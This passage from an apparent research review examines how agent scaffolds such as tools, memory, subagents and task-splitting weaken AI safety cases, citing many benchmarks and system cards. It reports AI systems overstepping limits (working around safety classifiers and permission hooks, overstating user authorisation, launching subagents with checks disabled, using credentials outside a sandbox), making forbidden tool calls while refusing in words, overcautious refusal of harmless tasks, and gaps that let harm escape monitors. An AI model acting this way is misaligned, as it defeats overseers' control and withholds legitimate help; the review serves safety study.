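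Jones and colleagues also had the weak model divide up the task, so their setup was a simple scaffold. Modern scaffolds routinely divide work among subagents for ordinary reasons. A filter that judges each subagent's request separately can likewise miss harm that is visible only when the requests are read together, even if nobody is trying to evade the filter. A developer can fix this within its own product by also running the filter on the whole session, but not when another part of the task goes to a different company's model.

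Skills raise the same problem. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) models a skill as a set of capabilities that an agent can use in any order. If two skills are safe together in every order, each is safe alone, but two skills that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. If each capability is used at most once, a skill with two capabilities allows four sequences: either one alone, or both in either order. Two such skills with no capability in common allow eight sequences separately and 64 together. A reviewer who vets the skills one at a time never examines the other 56, though most of those may be harmless.

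*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version for agents. In the smallest example, two capabilities together make a forbidden third one possible. For instance, one agent might be able to read medical records and another to send messages. If neither can do both, neither can leak a record alone, but they can together once a scaffold connects them. In this model, adding a component never reduces what the system can reach, much as adding a scaffold never lowers the maximum in an inability argument.

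Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is familiar from other fields. Spera examined 900 records of tasks involving several tools and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed two or more capabilities together. This figure measures how often tools depend on one another, not how often the combination is dangerous. Spera's mathematical model also treats a capability as permanent once gained, so it leaves out permissions that a scaffold can take away. Safety engineers have long known that connected parts can cause accidents in this way. As *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out, an accident can happen even when every component works as specified.

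A safeguard might instead inspect each program an agent asks to run. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no such safeguard can be perfect for all agents. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting the agent's behaviour then requires knowing whether the harmless program will ever finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. With limits on memory and running time, the answer can always be found in principle, but no known method finds it efficiently in every case.

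The theorem is about all possible agents, so it matters less to a developer with one product and some tolerance for risk. A filter can still be safe if it rejects every program it cannot show to be harmless, although it will then reject many useful ones. But if an agent can write and run any code, the proof does rule out a safeguard argument that assumes a filter can always tell dangerous programs from harmless ones.

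### Oversight arguments and the completeness of the record

An oversight argument requires someone or something to see a harmful action, recognise it as harmful and stop it in time. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The scaffold determines how much of that evidence exists and who receives it.

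Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions in the record it reads. If the record covers everything, 5% escape. If a new version of the scaffold then passes a fifth of the work to subagents whose steps are not recorded, the monitor catches only 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of harmful actions and 24% escape, although the model and the monitor have not changed. This assumes that harmful actions are equally common in the recorded and unrecorded work. More would escape if an attacker knew about the gap.

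Several ordinary layers can create such gaps:

- A monitor that reads only the main conversation may see a subagent's conclusion without the steps behind it.
- A false instruction can enter persistent memory in one session and affect an action weeks later. A monitor that reads each session separately may notice nothing wrong in either.
- A log of a call to an outside service shows the request and the reply, but not what the service did in between.
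- After compaction, a monitor that reads the same shortened history as the model may not know that the user once prohibited the action it is judging.

A developer can close most of these gaps by logging every subagent, recording where each stored note came from, and giving the monitor the full history. Outside services are harder to log because another organisation runs them. A complete record may also be too long for people to read. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that AI tools may select or summarise the evidence used in a safety case. The argument then depends on those tools as well as the monitor.

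The evidence available for oversight may also become less useful. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) examined five sources of information about AI systems, including models' written reasoning and the design of their memory. Drawing partly on 25 expert interviews, it concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were already weakening in the institute's tests.

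### Trustworthiness arguments and new settings

In a trustworthiness argument, good behaviour in tests counts as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A new scaffold gives the model different instructions, information and options, so the tests may no longer represent how it is used. Clymer and colleagues call this a distribution shift. Their examples include a system that behaves differently when it has more options and one whose preferences drift when it runs for a long time. New tools give a model more options, and compaction and persistent memory let it work for longer.

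*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that an agent that retains information across sessions may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. It recommends checking new information before the agent stores it in long-term memory, and saving checkpoints so developers can restore an earlier state. Without such measures, two copies of an approved product may behave differently after a month because their users have told them different things.

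One could write h(s) for the rate of harmful behaviour in scaffold s and again require the maximum over R to be low enough. The algebra is the same, but the maximum is much harder to find. Testers looking for the limit of a model's capability can sensibly try better tools, more attempts and more computing power, but they have no comparable guide to the scaffold in which a model will behave worst.

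*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested a scaffold that divides each question among several model calls. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. It also removed the multiple-choice options from most of those calls, so the figures may partly reflect a change in the test format. Even so, a developer who assumed that one model's result applied to the other would have got the direction wrong.

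Testing also cannot rule out rare failures. If a model does nothing harmful in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.1%, which would still allow around 1,000 failures in a million uses. Even this limit applies only to settings like those in the test.

Clymer and colleagues suggest having several AI systems check one another, so that one rare failure is not enough to cause a catastrophe. If three checks fail independently, each on 1% of tasks, all three fail together on one task in a million. But subagents that are copies of one model and read the same memory are not independent. If a false note in that memory misleads all three on one task in 1,000, they fail together about a thousand times as often as independent checks would.

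### The premises that each layer threatens

The same layer can weaken different premises in different arguments. The table covers layers that extend what a model can do. Each entry gives a premise that may stop being true when a developer adds or changes the layer.

| Layer | Inability | Safeguard | Oversight | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and outside services | Testers gave the model tools as powerful as these | Filters check what the tools fetch and send | Logs show what the services did | The model behaves as well when it has more options |
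| Retrieval | The model cannot get the knowledge it lacks | Filters check retrieved text as well as the user's request | The record includes the text the model read | The model does not obey harmful instructions in documents |
| Planning and retries | Measured attempts reflect what many attempts could achieve | A harmful task cannot pass as a series of harmless steps | The monitor can connect steps that belong to one plan | Behaviour on short tasks predicts behaviour on long ones |
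| Compaction | Results on short tasks show the limit on long ones | Safety instructions survive the summary | The monitor has the full history | The model keeps to restrictions it received much earlier |
| Persistent memory | The model cannot build on earlier attempts | Filters check stored notes as well as new requests | The monitor can trace an action to an earlier session | The model still behaves as it did when approved |
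| Subagents | Tests of one agent show what a team could do | Filters see the whole task | Logs include every subagent's steps | Copies of the model do not all fail together |

### When the scaffold is evidence for safety

A safety case can cite permissions, sandboxes and logs as evidence. If a product requires a person's approval before an agent changes a database, its developer can use that rule to argue that a mistaken command is unlikely to destroy data. Dropping the rule removes a premise of that argument, even if a newer model makes fewer mistakes.

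Simplifying a scaffold can therefore break a safety case too. Anthropic checked its large cut to the Claude Code system prompt with coding tests, which would not show whether a safety argument relied on one of the deleted sentences. A deleted rule may also have moved into software, as Codex's rule on committing code did. A reviewer needs to know where each control is, which the size of the scaffold does not show.

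An inability argument cannot use these restrictions as evidence if people can reach the model without them, because R then includes scaffolds with no restrictions. Google DeepMind presented a safety case about scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend) as an inability case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that it assumed good oversight within Google, so it was arguably a control case.

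A customer who buys access to the model does not also get Google's oversight. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the case's main claim was broader than its reasoning. The case claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but its reasoning covered only one internal setting. The reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, far above what many customers would accept.

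Barrett and colleagues tried to build a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work near people, to see what a customer would have to do. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The system in the safety case includes the Gemini 2.5 model, RobotCorp's own scaffold and permissions, and the software that monitors the agent's code. Any change to this system, such as a new model version, requires new validation before the agent can merge code again.

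Barrett and colleagues could not make the case for deployment as first planned. They extended the system to include the company's development process and protections in the robots themselves, and added more controls. They also narrowed the decision from whether to deploy to whether to invest in further controls and evidence. They identified challenges including the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and harmful code that might already be in robots the company had sold. This was an exercise on paper, so it cannot show whether the controls would work, but it does show how much of the argument a customer who buys only a model may have to supply.

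### Whether a margin or a stronger test is enough

If a model is far from dangerous, a developer making an inability argument can reasonably answer these concerns by showing a wide safety margin or by testing with the strongest scaffold available. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model fails even those in the best scaffold testers can build, only a very large advance in scaffolding would make it dangerous.

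The strongest scaffold for one model may not be the strongest for another, so testers have to search again for each model. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from enhancements, so a safety margin based on an older model may be too small for its successor. The most capable models have the least room for a margin, and Barrett and colleagues expect that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for these models.

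Two measures can partly strengthen safeguard arguments. Testers can build a scaffold that automatically splits harmful tasks into parts, and measure how often it gets past the filters. A capability margin also helps, because splitting a task is no use if the model cannot do the parts. Neither measure covers everything an attacker could do with another company's model. To cover that, testers would have to compare what attackers can achieve with and without the developer's model, and repeat the comparison as other models appear.

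For oversight arguments, the reply works only when the question is whether an agent could evade its monitor. Evasion is a capability, so a strong scaffold and a wide margin help there, but they don't fix missing records. In the earlier example, even a monitor that recognised every harmful action it saw would miss the 20% that happened outside the record. The developer has to trace where each layer sends its actions and check that the monitor receives them.

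Neither measure helps trustworthiness arguments much. A model does not necessarily behave worst in the most capable scaffold, and good scores in one scaffold may not carry over to another. Gringras concludes that developers should at least test each configuration they use. A developer can make this manageable by approving only a few configurations, so that R is small and known. This reduces flexibility, and a product that lets users connect their own tools has no complete list of configurations to test.

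Clymer and colleagues recommend expanding deployment in stages, so that developers can notice a rising rate of isolated failures before several happen at once. They caution that this may give no warning of failures with a common cause, such as when AI systems behave well until they can act together.

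## Experiments on how scaffolds change safety behaviour

A developer who cites a bare model's good behaviour as evidence about a product assumes that the model will behave as well inside the scaffold. Researchers can test this assumption by giving a model the same requests with and without the scaffold. Gringras did this with six models, in the experiment that produced the opposite sycophancy results for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4.

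### Six models in four configurations

The models were the versions on offer in February 2026. Each received up to 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful.
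- A sycophancy set has a user describe their background and views before asking for the model's opinion.

In the first configuration, the model answered directly. The second was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt. In the third, another call to the same model criticised the answer, and the model could then revise it once. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, called workers, answered one each, and a final call combined the answers.

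Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and the main analysis, publishing them before collecting the data. The plan treated two configurations as equivalent if they differed by less than 2 percentage points. Among later changes, Gringras replaced the original sycophancy questions in an addendum because they turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, and kept the originals as a control. The October 2026 revision of the study analyses 60,112 scored answers, and earlier versions give other totals.

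The table shows the share of safe answers when each model answered directly, and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
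| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On average, ReAct and the critic met the test for equivalence. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually failed to pass the answer options to the workers. In a sample of runs that Gringras inspected, the options appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts that asked a model to split a question, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts sent to workers. Most workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final call, which did see the options, had to turn their answers into a choice.

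Gringras then put the answer options back into the workers' prompts for 200 of the BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 29 of the 32 it had lost. DeepSeek and Mistral recovered just under two-thirds of their losses, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered none.

The format of a question affects safety scores even without map-reduce. In a separate test, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were higher on the safety questions, by 4.8 points for BBQ, 5.7 for TruthfulQA and 19.6 for sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

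Such measurements can also change when researchers recheck them. In an earlier blog post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras put the BBQ gap at 16.2 points. The gap later changed only because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. Gringras also concluded in the post that the scaffold effect was really a format effect. He is more cautious in the October version, because restoring the options changed the workers' prompts in other ways and did not help every model.

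Much of the 7.3-point fall is therefore a measurement effect and should not be read as a loss of good values. It is still a problem for products that divide tasks this way, because a scaffold that drops answer options could just as easily drop a restriction the user had set.

The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts can also change safety scores. Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With mild instructions, no model's accuracy on BBQ moved by more than 4 points. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. Most of the loss came from questions whose passage contained the answer, because the models more often replied that they could not tell. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points. A developer who adds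 a review step for safety may therefore raise one safety score and lower another.

### What the averages hide

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by just 0.4 points, but the share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. A safety argument about either model that relied on the average would be badly wrong.

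One possible reason is that Opus 4.6 passed on the user's views more often when it split the question. Its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of cases, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions mentioned these views and 46.0% of the time when they didn't. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and the two groups of questions may differ in other ways.

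A scaffold can also improve the average score while making a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Map-reduce improved the average result on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points, partly because some models refused fewer harmless requests. But Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

Gringras discloses a conflict of interest in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the work of building the test software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding Opus from the results reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points. Ruling out subtler advantages, such as prompts that happen to suit Opus, would require an independent replication.

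The near-equivalence of ReAct also comes from a limited test. The loop had no access to the web, files or other people's data, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. The benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, so they provide little direct evidence about help with weapons, cyberattacks or deliberate deception. Gringras did not test those because the results could reveal new methods of attack.

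### Refusals by agents that can act

Other researchers gave models tools that could do harm if they worked as described. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reviews the early results. On BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, GPT-4o complied with 12% of requests in a chat and 74% when it controlled a browser. On AgentHarm, a similar set for agents with other tools, Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% when no one tried to bypass its refusals.

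These models are old, and a newer one did far better on AgentHarm. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which carried out none of the harmful tasks with or without a safety scaffold. But with no scaffold it also refused 78% of the harmless tasks in the same benchmark, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it can tell harmful tasks from harmless ones.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for cases where a model refuses in words but acts anyway. They gave six models simulated tools in areas such as finance, education and law, and asked for data the models should not retrieve. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and ended with a refusal. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

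Some of these cases may be less serious than they look, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text of the last message. A model that looked up the records and then declined to share them would count as a case. In their separate measure of actual leaks, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call and put personal data in its answer in 46% of runs with a neutral prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 11%.

The system prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs when the prompt encouraged tool use and in 73% when it told the model to check for authorisation first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 74% to 95%. However, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude's lead came mostly from using tools less, so a new scaffold that made it use them more could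 erase much of that lead.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested more directly what changes when a bare model becomes an agent. They wrote matching versions of each harmful request, one for a plain chat and others for a model with tools, and counted only requests that the model had refused in the chat. Across five open-weight models, 10% to 52% of those requests led to unsafe tool calls when the model had tools. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the scaffold.

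The study also examined the models' internal activity for an explanation. Earlier research had linked one pattern of this activity to refusal, and in four of the five models that pattern was weaker when tools were available. Artificially restoring it prevented some unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The weaker pattern is probably part of the cause, but restoring it is not an easy fix for developers.

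### Scientific agents

The five models in that experiment were fairly small or old. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) used more recent ones. They put four GPT models into five scaffolds built for scientific work and made 50 harmful requests about chemistry. They counted a request as successful if the model gave a harmful answer in at least one of three attempts. They also ran an adaptive attack, in which software rewrites a request based on the model's earlier answers.

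The table gives the change in success rate from the bare model, in percentage points, for the oldest and newest of the four models.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.2, direct request | GPT-6-Luna, direct request | GPT-5.2, adaptive attack | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | −2 | −20 | +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | 0 | +20 | +24 |
| Biomni | +22 | 0 | +20 | +26 |
| STELLA | 0 | −2 | +6 | +28 |
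| DrugAgent | +70 | 0 | +2 | +6 |

GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct requests without a scaffold and 72% in DrugAgent. GPT-6-Luna kept refusing direct requests in every scaffold, which is good evidence that newer models can be more robust. But the adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests against the bare GPT-6-Luna and on 8% to 30% when the model was in a scaffold. A developer who tested only the bare model, even with the adaptive attack, would have missed most of this weakness.

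Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the answers and did not have chemists check whether they would work. They also ran the adaptive attack only once and could not tell which part of each scaffold was responsible. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) also does not isolate the cause. QwQ-32B gave harmful answers to 7% of requests by itself and to many more as a research agent, but the agent setup added retrieval, longer prompts, assigned roles and several steps all at once.

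### Agents that learn from experience

In these experiments the scaffold stayed the same throughout a test. With persistent memory, it changes as people use the agent.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared agents' safety before and after they built up memories of earlier tasks. Some agents became more willing to produce unsafe code. Others learned to repeat whatever had earned good ratings, even when it did not serve the user. In a simulated customer service job, the change could be sudden, apparently set off by particular incidents. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) used a stricter design, in which household robot agents gathered experience only on harmless tasks and then faced a separate set of harmful instructions. It also reported a loss of safety, although the model never changed.

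*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite parts of their own scaffold. A simulated personal assistant did ordinary tasks, such as preparing for a medical appointment, and could update its instructions, memory handling or tools. The researchers then switched off updates and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely. An identical assistant that had never updated itself did the same tasks.

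The assistants that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others. The researchers had used software to search for tasks where only the updated assistant would fail the safety criteria, so the failure figures on the final tasks, 43.9% for the updated assistants and zero for the others, are misleading as rates. Across all the candidate tasks the researchers tried, the updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others failed 833 (24%). These figures also come from a search for failures, so they do not show how often such failures occur in normal use.

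Useful changes can go wrong. For example, one assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Updates to tools and skills led to the most failures, on 56% of the selected tasks, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory.

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory but only 55% of those that came from tools. When the fault is inside a tool's code, the model's reasoning can look harmless. An oversight argument for such an agent would also need someone to inspect the tools.

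### Groups of agents

Gringras's critic and map-reduce scaffolds both called one model several times, but map-reduce was the only one in which most calls included just part of the question. Dividing the work also seems to be the main problem in larger groups of agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made from the same model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

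Ten of the twelve tasks asked for business advice in situations based on real cases where US regulators acted against a company. The other two involved writing software, such as a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where missing more cases saves money. The teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. In the main experiment, which used Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics.

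For the business advice, another model graded ethics on a scale of 1 to 7, using criteria based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Part of the gap arose because they refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, about 78% of the original. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also rated single agents higher.

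Shen and colleagues concluded from the records that agents with narrow jobs lost sight of ethical limits on the whole task. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so a refusal that would have ended a single agent's work had little effect on the team's. Simple review steps did not eliminate this difference between teams and single agents.

The tasks were designed to set profit against ethics, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary office work. Opus 4.1 is also an old model, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model behaves this way. Their result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a team of well-behaved agents must behave well. Unlike in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, no attacker had split up the task to get around a refusal.

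### Scaffolds that made systems safer

A scaffold can also correct a model's faults. In *The Harness Is the Contract*, Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 146 questions that people might ask public services in South Australia. Their scaffold added rules for sensitive subjects, restricted the model to approved government sources, and made it state in a fixed format whether it was refusing and why.

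Without the scaffold, refusal rates ranged from 1% for GPT-5.4-mini to 97% for Claude Opus 4.7. With it, the difference between the highest and lowest rates shrank to 22 points. Opus 4.7 should have answered all the low-risk questions, but it refused 93% of them without the scaffold and none with it. All ten models also improved on refusal F1, which is high only if a model makes most of the refusals it should and few that it shouldn't.

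The F1 gains are hard to interpret because the scaffold received some of the answers. For all 16 questions that the model should refuse, the scaffold added an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, so Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues could not measure the gain without this hint. In a real service, another program would have to identify those questions and would make mistakes.

The fall in needless refusals is more convincing, since the harmless questions came with no such hint. It may have happened simply because the scaffold always told models to prefer a limited answer to a refusal. Fewer needless refusals are still an improvement for the public, and a government agency can achieve this without retraining a model.

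Blocking a model's actions in software can help even when the model behaves no better. Cartagena and Teixeira ran some of their tests with rules that stopped forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from results. With a neutral prompt, the rules reduced leaks by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. The models tried to make forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. These rules support a safeguard argument, but they are not evidence that the model is more trustworthy.

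Researchers can also search for safer designs automatically. Gringras cites Rosser and Foerster, who used an evolutionary method to generate and select multi-agent scaffolds and reported a 79.4% improvement in safety. This shows that the effect of using several agents depends on how they work together. But a scaffold selected for its score on one test may do worse on another, as did the one Kim and colleagues optimised for LawBench.

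*Enmo Safety* tested a safety scaffold against prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions meant to hijack the model. The scaffold cut the attack's success rate from 8% to zero, but each benchmark had only 25 test items, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### How far a bare-model result carries over

Several recent benchmarks suggest that the choice of model affects safety much more than the scaffold does. *ShellBench* (2026) analysed 53,100 runs of agents on everyday computer tasks. Across eleven models run in the same scaffolds, the model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in safety failures and the scaffold for 4.7%. Agents failed a safety criterion 3 percentage points more often in Claude Code than in Codex, but the difference almost disappeared among runs that produced files. In *ActBench* (2026), which tests agents against malicious content, changing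 the scaffold changed the rate of successful attacks by 20.7 percentage points, while changing the model changed it by 69.4.

Better models also cause fewer accidents. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), GPT-4 did unintended harm, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26% of simulated office tasks, compared with 1.9% for Claude Fable 5.

These are strong reasons for a buyer to choose a good model first, but they matter less for a safety case, which usually concerns a product whose model is already fixed. The share of variation due to the model also depends on which models the researchers include. If half are weak, the model will seem to explain almost everything. The developer needs to know how much the chosen model's behaviour changes between scaffolds, which varies greatly by model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested whether agents damage correct work after a user wrongly accuses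 them of a mistake. Grok-4.5 did so in 27% of cases in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed between 48% and 50% in every scaffold.

*HarnessRisk* (2026) found that attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often in one scaffold as in another. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that among coding agents, the scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more, because weaker ones often caused harm in every scaffold. If that holds more widely, scaffolds will still need testing as models improve. The scaffold can also change how models rank against each other. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a small Qwen model followed banking rules best of four models when a reviewer checked its work and worst when it had to search for the rules itself, although the differences between models next to each other in the rankings were within the margin of error.

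Most of these benchmarks compare one scaffold with another, so they do not test how adding a scaffold to a bare model changes its safety. The experiments that do include a bare model, such as those by Gringras and by Lee and colleagues, are enough to reject a general rule that good behaviour carries over. They also do not support a general rule that it fails to carry over, because safety improved or hardly changed in many combinations of model and scaffold. A developer can use a bare-model result as a starting point, but needs to test the actual configuration before treating that result as evidence about the product.

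The largest gap in this research concerns severe risks. *SchemeArena* (2026) studies scheming by agents with tools, varying one factor at a time, but it uses older models, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another model simulates the tools' responses. An agent might behave differently with real tools, or after weeks of work with the same memory. Most of the experiments in this research also study either one change at a time or a whole scaffold at once, so few could show whether two layers that are each harmless, such as a new memory system and a new set of subagents, become unsafe together.

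## What system cards and risk reports say about scaffolds

Most published experiments on scaffolds don't test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Developers do, and they publish the results in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model or product. A risk report covers the models a developer used over some period and gives the developer's argument about how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. To rely on either document, a reader has to work out what software surrounded the model during the tests, what software surrounds it in use, and whether the conclusion is about the model or the product.

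### Two names for one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two names for the same model weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

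Anthropic chooses which version to test based on what it wants to learn. It tests Mythos to measure what the underlying model can do. An inability argument has to be based on that measurement, because an attacker may get past the safeguards. Anthropic tests Fable to see what ordinary users will encounter, and for some tests it uses a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. The card states which version each test used.

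This division is sensible, but the names identify only the safeguards and who has access, not which tools, memory or subagents the model had. Mythos 5.1 has the same name and weights whether it answers one question without tools or directs a team of agents overnight, so the reader has to look for the scaffold in the description of each test.

Some tests cover particular products or uses. Anthropic tested how the model responded to malicious requests in Claude Code and while controlling a computer. Anthropic also measured resistance to prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and web browsing, and tested several agents working together on programming tasks.

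Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. On claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt, which is part of the scaffold, improved its handling of both single requests and longer conversations. A company that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt, so it cannot assume that its users will get the same protection.

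Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched subagents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the individual outputs it monitored, and concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

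Testing the bare model could not have revealed any of this, because a bare model has no subagents to launch and no permission checks to disable. These examples also show that a scaffold's restrictions can change while the agent works. If an agent can start a subagent with fewer restrictions than its own, a safety case has to cover the scaffolds the agent can create as well as the one the developer supplied.

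Wider access can add risks even if the software stays the same. Anthropic noted in its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that making Fable 5 generally available had opened new pathways to harm.

### A biology exercise with product faults

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 included an exercise on biological and chemical risk in which the product itself caused problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. The relevant threshold, CB-2, is the point at which a model could functionally replace the rare experts whose skills currently limit the development of new weapons.

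Participants used the model to work on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage group and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth group said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 in the equivalent exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed but wanted to know how high a score would have changed the decision.

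The teams also had significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and wrote that they did not necessarily reflect the model's capability. The problems are relevant to what people can do with the current product, but they weaken the evidence on whether the model could ever replace a rare expert, because Anthropic or a customer could fix them without changing the model.

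Fixing the faults might not have raised the scores much, because Anthropic also reported that the model cited literature of only superficial relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. A smoother interface would not correct poor judgement, though a scaffold with a good separate checker might correct some of it. Repeating the exercise with a few teams after fixing the faults would show how much the faults had affected the results.

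Anthropic also ran Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which tests more directly what happens when a protective layer fails. According to Help Net Security's November 2026 article on the release, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This supports a trustworthiness argument because the newer model usually stayed within its limits even when the software did not enforce them, but the test covers only one kind of restriction.

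### The argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a full safety case. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight main claims. The first is an inability argument that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

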